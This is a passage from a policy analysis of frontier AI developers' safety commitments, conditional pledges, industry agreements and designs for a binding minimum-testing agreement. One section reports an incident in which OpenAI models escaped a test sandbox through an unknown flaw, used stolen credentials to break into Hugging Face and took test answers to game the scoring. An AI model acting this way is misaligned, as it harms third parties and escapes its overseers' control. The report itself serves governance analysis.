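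OpenAI judges all four conditions itself. Under the framework, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders can partly help check the first condition, since anyone with access to a rival's released model can test what it refuses to do, but they cannot easily examine the safeguards around a model that the rival uses only internally. By November 2026, OpenAI said it did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, which makes it harder to believe that it could rigorously confirm that a rival's standards were not comparable.

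The clause may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new wording will matter beyond the company's own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

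Anthropic's position came to depend on its rivals when it dropped an earlier promise to pause in February 2026. It had made that promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 3.0 of the policy instead introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

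Anthropic's condition is easier to meet than OpenAI's. OpenAI may relax its requirements only if a rival has released a dangerous system with weaker safeguards. Anthropic may continue development if a rival is close behind, even if that rival is careful. If two careful laboratories were equally advanced and both followed Anthropic's rule, each could continue developing a model that neither could make safe. Kaplan argued that the world is no safer when one company pauses and the rest race ahead, and Tech Trenches, though critical of the change, accepts this logic. The same logic leads to the bad outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, so a promise that lets companies act on it cannot prevent that outcome.

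Developers can also change such policies with little notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the fuller definition it had promised was missing when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third level, in May 2025. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main list of changes on its website did not mention the dropped promise. A marked-up copy linked from the same page did, but few people would look there. A rival that had relied on the original promise would have had no say in the revision.

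### Matching the lowest and matching the highest

Whether companies promise to match the weaker or the stronger testing among them can matter more than the standard they start from. Suppose two labs, Ash and Birch, both test for eight weeks, and then Birch tests one release for only five to meet a deadline. If each lab must then match the shorter of the two labs' most recent tests before each later release, both will test for five weeks from then on, whereas if each must match the longer, both will test for eight.

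| Release | Both match the lowest: Ash, Birch | Both match the highest: Ash, Birch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 weeks, 8 weeks | 8 weeks, 8 weeks |
| Second, when Birch hurries | 8 weeks, 5 weeks | 8 weeks, 5 weeks |
| Third | 5 weeks, 5 weeks | 8 weeks, 8 weeks |
| Fourth | 5 weeks, 5 weeks | 8 weeks, 8 weeks |

If both match the lowest, one hurried release lowers the standard for good, because no later test can be longer than the shorter of the last two. If both match the highest, Birch returns to eight weeks and the lapse does no lasting damage. False information works the same way. If both labs match the lowest and Ash wrongly hears that Birch tested for five weeks, Ash cuts its next test to five and Birch follows, so both end up testing for five weeks.

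If the labs follow different rules, their testing periods stay different. Suppose Ash tests for eight weeks and always matches the longest period, while Birch tests for five and always matches the shortest. Neither lab changes, so Ash's good example has no effect on Birch, and Ash loses customers at every release.

The case for matching the highest standard leaves out why Birch might want to cut its tests. If Birch knows that Ash will test fully whatever happens, it tests briefly because, in the earlier table, that earns it 8 instead of 6. But if Birch knows that Ash will see its choice and copy it, Birch does better to test fully and earn 6, because it earns only 4 when both labs test briefly. Ash's threat to match a low standard can therefore keep both labs at a high one, although both will test briefly if Ash has to carry out the threat.

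Ash's threat to cut its tests if Birch does works only if Ash can see how long Birch tests before Ash finishes its own tests, and if Birch believes Ash would follow through. The threat won't make a lab like Cedar test longer, because Cedar tests briefly whatever Ash does, so a promise to match the shortest testing period would only shorten Ash's own tests.

OpenAI's clause would do little to deter a rival from undercutting it. The company says only that it "may" adjust its safeguards, it has to meet several conditions first, and it says it would remain more protective than the rival. This is probably good for the public, because the same features limit how far safeguards fall if a rival does undercut OpenAI. But because the clause deters so little, it mostly serves to give OpenAI an excuse for lowering its own safeguards.

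### Slowing down if others do

In Anthropic's June 2026 statement, *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that AI might become able to design and train its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. They wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if reliable systems existed for checking compliance and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

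Anthropic's statement applies only if the other leading developers slow down and Anthropic can verify that they have. Someone would first have to build the systems for checking this, which Anthropic says it will help to research. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Even if all this happened, Anthropic has said only what it expects it would do and has not promised to do it.

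Tech Trenches had called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. The objection has some force. If a pledge depends on five other developers and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of slowing down, all five will do so only about one time in three. With ten developers, the chance falls to about one in nine. But developers' decisions are not really independent. In an assurance game, each developer that visibly slows down gives the next one more reason to join, so the odds might improve quickly after the first few.

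Getting the first few developers to start testing fully is difficult. If Ash and Birch have each promised to test fully once the other does, both can test briefly forever without breaking their promises. One of them has to go first, or both have to start on an agreed date. Separate conditional promises don't settle who starts or when, and settling that is much of what a mutual agreement would add.

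Other critics questioned the motive. The statement came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw it as a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company kept racing towards it. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". The timing gives some reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would slow down if its conditions were met. Anthropic also acknowledges that those conditions are hard to meet, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and a company that carried on in secret could take the lead.

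Anthropic added that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes, but its statement includes none of these. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, addressed the first two in a proposal on 22 November. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that developers would commit not to cross common capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next small piece of text, with lower figures meaning better predictions.

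A shared measure would help each company tell whether its condition had been met, but perplexity has problems as that measure. According to Diario TI, Pachocki acknowledged that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI also reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. If Ash and Birch measured perplexity differently, each could honestly believe that it was below the limit and that the other had crossed it.

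### Slowing down without waiting for others

Anthropic dropped the condition about rivals in November 2026, at least for some measures. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, until January, a planned delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model, and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others.

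Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Besides pausing general releases, Anthropic limited internal use of one model during testing.

The other new measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but it may use it for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and he wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

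The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic only a little, because its researchers can still use the previous model during the wait. If the new model would have made their work 10 per cent faster, to take an invented figure, they lose about 1.4 days of progress over the two weeks. They would lose more if the new model were much better. The small delay may be why Anthropic could adopt the rule alone. The six-week delay to pretraining is a larger sacrifice, because it is a good part of a lead of a few months.

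Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports. OpenAI also slowed down in 2026 without making this depend on what a rival did. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company as pacing both the development and the release of its models, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

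The most serious criticism of Anthropic's measures is that nobody outside the company can check them. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original pretraining date, will not see when pretraining starts, and must accept Anthropic's judgement of when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so customers had little sign of a slowdown.

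Some independent evidence suggests that the delay was real. On 26 October, more than a month before Amodei's essay, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches concedes that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay, but it does not show that the work would otherwise have started in November, or that six weeks is long enough to fix what needed fixing. The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay is weak evidence about the cost of delay, especially since index funds had to buy the shares that day.

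The 14-day rule is harder to check than the delay. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work, and many could count as either safety or capabilities work. A study of why a model makes mistakes in long tasks, for example, might help researchers both control the next model and make it more capable. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but the essay does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

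Evaluators working inside the company could do some of this. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but finds that they have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would want to know more than the evaluators have been able to publish so far.

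Amodei's November essay also raises doubts about Anthropic's June statement. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, not on what rivals do. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company would notice if it were wrong.

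The two documents are compatible if Amodei means a pause by American companies alone, which is how Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. But a pause that every leading developer joined would still delay the benefits, and Amodei would still believe that safe development was possible. Mowshowitz therefore asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Rivals would want to know too. If Anthropic would be glad to pause once others did, good verification might be enough to get it to join, but if it would still think a pause undesirable, its June statement gives competitors much less reason to go first.

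## What developers have agreed together so far

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have made several joint commitments on safety. Most of these commitments mention testing, but each company still decides how much to test and when to release its models. A standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed in 2026 could change this, but as of early December it was still a plan.

### The Frontier Model Forum

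Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its aims included safety research, best practices for developing and releasing models, and sharing information with lawmakers and academics, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum still had those six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belongs to it.

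The Forum has published guidance on testing, mostly about biological risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes two such papers from 2025. One sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a developer should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. The other describes an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". This gives members a shared idea of when a model may need more scrutiny, but it doesn't bind them to specific tests or a set length of testing.

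The members' only known contract with one another on safety dates from March 2025. All of them signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems.
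- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon or to act without human control.

If Ash finds a jailbreak that works on its own model, for example, it can warn Birch, whose model may have the same weakness. But sharing is voluntary, so Ash breaks no promise if it keeps quiet.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement. They had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had drawn on the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer questions that could help either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next. In May, its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage such exchanges.

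The Forum says little about antitrust in these documents. It reports that members' experts and lawyers spent a year defining what the companies could share, and that its procedures protect intellectual property and ensure "antitrust compliance", but it does not explain how. The narrow scope probably helps with compliance, since none of the three categories covers prices, release dates or the length of tests.

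The third category comes closest to commercial secrets. If Ash tells Birch that its unreleased model can find software flaws no earlier model could, Birch learns something about Ash's next product. The Forum has confirmed that members share information about dangerous capabilities, but not what they shared or whether they shared it before release. These conversations could plausibly touch on future products, but there is no public evidence that members use them to coordinate releases.

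Because the agreement's scope is narrow, developers also can't use it to verify one another's testing. Birch may learn about a flaw in Ash's model without learning whether Ash ran its full set of tests.

### Promises to test before release

In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems internally and externally before release, partly with independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented this as a way to ensure that products were safe before the public got them. Nine more companies later made the same commitments. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them. They also set no minimum testing time and no result that a model had to reach, so OpenAI could compress its tests of GPT-4o into a week and still say that it had kept its commitment.

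The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment, set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

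That last promise does put a condition on release, but each company sets its own thresholds, even if it consults governments and others. Suppose Ash considers a model too dangerous if it gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, while Birch considers a model too dangerous only if it could guide a novice through the whole process. If both companies built equally capable models that gave meaningful help but couldn't guide a novice through the whole process, Ash would have to hold its model back and Birch could release its model at once. Both would have kept the Seoul commitments.

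The commitments do not include a penalty either, so a breach leads mainly to bad publicity. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking them. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish a detailed account of its safety tests until late April. Google said it was keeping its public commitments. No body was responsible for deciding who was right, and the dispute did not release other companies from their promises.

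### How companies scored on earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) turned the eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

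These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, so the low score does not prove that security was poor. High scores are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI came top even though its own staff had described rushed tests, and a rubric that rewards a company for reporting its tests may not detect that they were rushed. A rival needs that information to decide whether to trust the company.

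In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

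This study grades documents, so a company with a vague framework might still behave carefully. The criteria are also demanding, because the methods of older industries may not suit a technology whose failures are hard to predict. The missing pause thresholds are still a serious gap, because outsiders cannot check a company's promise if it has not said in advance which result would make it stop. The Seoul signatories had promised to set out such limits.

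Neither study shows what the companies would have done without the commitments, and they may well have published fewer than twelve frameworks. The scores are mostly a reason for a developer not to assume that its rivals will fully carry out a vague promise.

### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the tests could measure the models' own behaviour.

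Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, such as requests for help with drugs or weapons. But it also found that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, which reduced the number of false statements they made but also made them less useful.

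The exercise did not set a minimum for testing, and no release depended on it, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already released all the models. Neither company was obliged to repeat it. Relations between them were also fragile. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests.

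Still, the exercise is evidence that competitors can examine each other's models without merging their research. Rivals could use such tests to check an agreement that requires a model to reach a certain result. The tests would be less useful for checking an agreement to test for a set number of weeks, since a good result does not show how long the developer worked to get it. To prevent a dangerous release, Birch would also have to test Ash's model before Ash released it, which would show Birch what Ash was about to sell.

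### The Hugging Face incident and the July letter

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems and steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. METR, which investigated afterwards, thought the attack was more about learning how the test was scored than taking the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

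The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says company emails showed executives calling for faster model testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If that is accurate, rushing made the testing itself dangerous. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the research model, which OpenAI said it never intended to release.

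On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI development deliberately. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement.

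The letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. They signed as individuals, and although some of them run their companies, they made no promise on behalf of those companies. The letter sets no minimum for testing and contains no commitment that a developer could breach. It is useful as evidence of opinion. If senior people at four rival companies all say they want a way to slow down together, each company has a little more reason to think the others would cooperate.

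### The talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

People involved in the companies' talks told CNN that the catalyst was an essay published in July by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Hassabis proposed an American body that would test advanced models before deployment. The industry would fund it, independent experts would staff it and the government would oversee it. The attack probably made the talks more urgent, since it brought pressure from the public and Congress, but the evidence that it started them is weak.

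Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, which revealed the talks that month. OpenAI then confirmed that it was working with the other two companies on the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the three had been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to do so. Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver, Business Today reported. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development.

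Lehane was giving OpenAI's view of the talks at the time. Competitors may face little legal danger in discussing how to measure a biological risk, but that doesn't mean they could also agree on how long to hold back their products.

By late September the plan was more definite. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Stan adds that the standards would cover pre-deployment testing, incident reports and the certification of external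 auditors.

The companies modeled the proposed AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and most brokerage firms have to belong to it by law. No law would require AI developers to join the proposed body, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. If expulsion were the worst penalty, a developer that wanted to release early could leave, and might lose little beyond its reputation and a certificate.

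Others in the industry object to the project. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. His worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford many compulsory tests more easily than a small one. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against such a body. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said there was "no consensus" among the companies about what the standards should be.

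OpenAI has confirmed that the talks took place and that they concerned a standards body. Unnamed sources supplied the body's name, its timetable and the claim that it would be independent of government. It is not publicly known whether the three companies also discussed release dates or minimum testing periods. No reliable source had reported the body's launch by 4 December.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

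On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditor's reports. The controls include monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment and giving the staff who oversee it enough authority.

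Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and Amodei said on the day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials met company representatives. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, each company would aim to have its board committee meet, and the companies committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place.

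This is the closest the accord comes to setting a minimum, but it covers the controls that keep models out of systems they shouldn't enter, rather than safety testing. Suppose Ash logs everything its agents do on the internet and can cut off their access within a minute. Those controls might have contained an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but nobody would know from them whether Ash will test its next model for eight weeks or three. An auditor could still be a useful start, since someone who already inspects a company's controls could later inspect its tests too.

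The accord is separate from a scheme under which developers can give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. Trump ordered officials to design the scheme in June (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). It would work much like a common waiting period if every developer submitted every model for the full thirty days, but taking part is voluntary and thirty days is the maximum. The government has also not published which models qualify or how it reviews them, so developers cannot use the scheme to find out how thoroughly the government has checked a rival's model.

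A different group of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November, along with six governments, including those of France and Canada. Cohere's chief had complained of a cartel two months earlier. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings of danger and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

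Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and testing tools. If they complete it, two developers could at least compare their results. It is less clear whether a poor result would delay a release. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

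### Whether any of these is a non-undercutting agreement

No undertaking made public by early December 2026 clearly has all three features of a non-undercutting agreement.

| Undertaking | Do rivals promise one another anything? | Does it set a condition on testing or release? | Does one company's breach free the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No, each promised the government | Yes, tests before release, but no minimum | No |
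| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not clearly | Yes, but each company sets its own thresholds | No |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement, 2025 | Yes | No | Sharing is voluntary anyway |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-evaluation, 2025 | Yes, for one exercise | No | Not stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | No | No | Nothing to breach |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Not clearly | No, it covers controls and audits | Not stated |
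| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes, together with governments | Only a plan for common evaluations | Not stated |
| Proposed standards body | Probably, if it launches | Probably, standards for tests before release | Unknown |

Of the existing undertakings, the Seoul commitments come closest to a non-undercutting agreement, because a company that kept them would sometimes have to withhold a model. To turn them into such an agreement, the companies would have to replace their separate thresholds with a shared minimum. Each would also have to commit to the others to meet that minimum, with the right to stop meeting it if one of them cheated.

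These agreements give a company no right to stop testing if its rivals do, which binds it more tightly on paper. But developers have accepted such unconditional duties mainly where the duties are loose. A possible reason is that a company with no agreed way to suspend a strict duty may rewrite it instead, as Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 from its promise to pause suggests.

The companies' behaviour that autumn gives little support to the idea that they had a private agreement, though one could have gone unreported, and the four consumers who sued them allege something similar. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days later. That month OpenAI also said it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable safety standards, which would be odd if they had already promised OpenAI that they would.

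## How a binding agreement could be designed

Developers that wanted to replace their separate promises with a binding agreement would have to decide which models it covers and how much testing it requires. They would also need rules for when a developer must hold a model back, what ends the hold and who decides. Since each developer could gain by cheating, they would need a way to check compliance and a penalty for a breach.

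### Which models, and how much testing

An agreement needs a threshold for which models it covers, because covering every model would delay small updates for no benefit. The threshold could be based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which is easy to measure and which developers know in advance. But training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Test results are a better guide, but developers would have to test every model to get them. A short screening test for every model, with full tests for those that score highly, would mostly solve this.

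Updates are harder to cover. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Requiring full tests for every version could leave a developer with several models waiting at once. But if only the first version needs them, a developer could test a mild version and add the dangerous capabilities two weeks later. A sensible rule would require new tests whenever an update scores much higher than the tested version on a test for dangerous capabilities.

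The agreement could also cover models that a company uses only internally, like the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Rivals could put the same rule in a contract, but they would struggle to enforce it because they can see one another's releases but not their internal work.

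An agreement can define the minimum safety testing as a period of time, a list of tests or a required result. A period is the easiest to check, but a developer can fill it with weak tests. A list ensures that specific tests are run, but it goes out of date, and developers may train their models to do well on tests they know. A required result addresses the danger most directly. However, someone has to choose the passing score, and every company with a model near completion has a reason to argue for an easy one.

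A minimum testing period also removes the reward for hurrying. If nobody may release before the end of week eight, a company gains nothing by squeezing its tests into one week, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. Unfortunately, it also gains nothing by automating its tests to do the same work faster.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that deals mainly with when developers should pause work and when they can resume it. As Felstead describes it, the scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. A developer whose model fails stops working on that model, and its rivals stop developing similar models once they hear of the failure. During the pause, researchers study the capability and look for ways to make it less dangerous. The developers resume work when their models meet defined safety thresholds.

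Suppose a new model guides an untrained tester through making a known virus. Its developer stops work and reports the failure, and two rivals with similar models stop too. The first developer finds that the ability came from laboratory manuals in the training data. It removes them, retrains the model and repeats the test. It may resume work once the model no longer gives useful help.

When one developer's model fails a safety test, the agreement could require its rivals to pause as well. Models of similar size, trained on similar data, probably have similar abilities, so the rivals' models might fail too. And if only the developer that reported the failure had to pause, its rivals would overtake it, so every developer would have a reason not to test very hard. But a collective pause also gives developers a shared interest in easy tests, because each loses time when any of them fails. An outsider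 should therefore choose the tests.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme is stricter than a non-undercutting agreement in that it stops development as well as release. But it is also looser, because it applies only after a model fails its tests, so a company whose model passes a very brief set of tests never has to wait.

The scheme can bind developers more or less tightly. In the voluntary version, each developer decides whether to pause, under public pressure. This is the simplest to start, but developers can still undercut one another, which is the problem that made them want an agreement. In a formal agreement, they commit to pausing before anyone knows whose model will fail. That is the best time to commit, because no company yet knows whether the rule will help or hurt it.

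In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Every model gets the same tests, and a developer can report a failure without showing its rivals how its model works. Felstead points out that the developers still restrain one another here, because one company's failure stops another company's product. He adds that Congress could instead require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. The private versions carry more legal risk as the commitment gets stronger.

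### Amodei's second step

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

In the second step, the companies would set common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The standards could include a minimum for testing, and if the companies promised one another to meet it, they would have a non-undercutting agreement. The limits are a form of pacing, and would restrain even a company that tested every model thoroughly. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, which could include an antitrust waiver.

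The law firm Holland & Knight says the companies could agree on capability checkpoints. A model able to exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate would then need specified alignment certificates before its developer could release it or develop it further. According to the firm, Amodei also suggested that the companies could limit training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

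A checkpoint slows down only a model that has become dangerous and that its developer cannot yet show to be safe, whereas a limit on compute slows down every model, including harmless ones. The advantage of a compute limit is that nobody has to agree on what a test result means, but developers can get around it, for example by dividing one large training run into several smaller ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes that Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

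Amodei wrote that laws take time, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, he summarised the second step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, which gives governments a larger role than the original wording did.

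Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow down. He added that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, the companies are more likely to agree on conditions for release than on limits on research.

### The example agreement

Three developers, A, B and C, together hold most of the market for frontier models. They sign a contract with five clauses:

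1. Each developer tests any model above an agreed capability threshold for at least eight weeks before releasing it.
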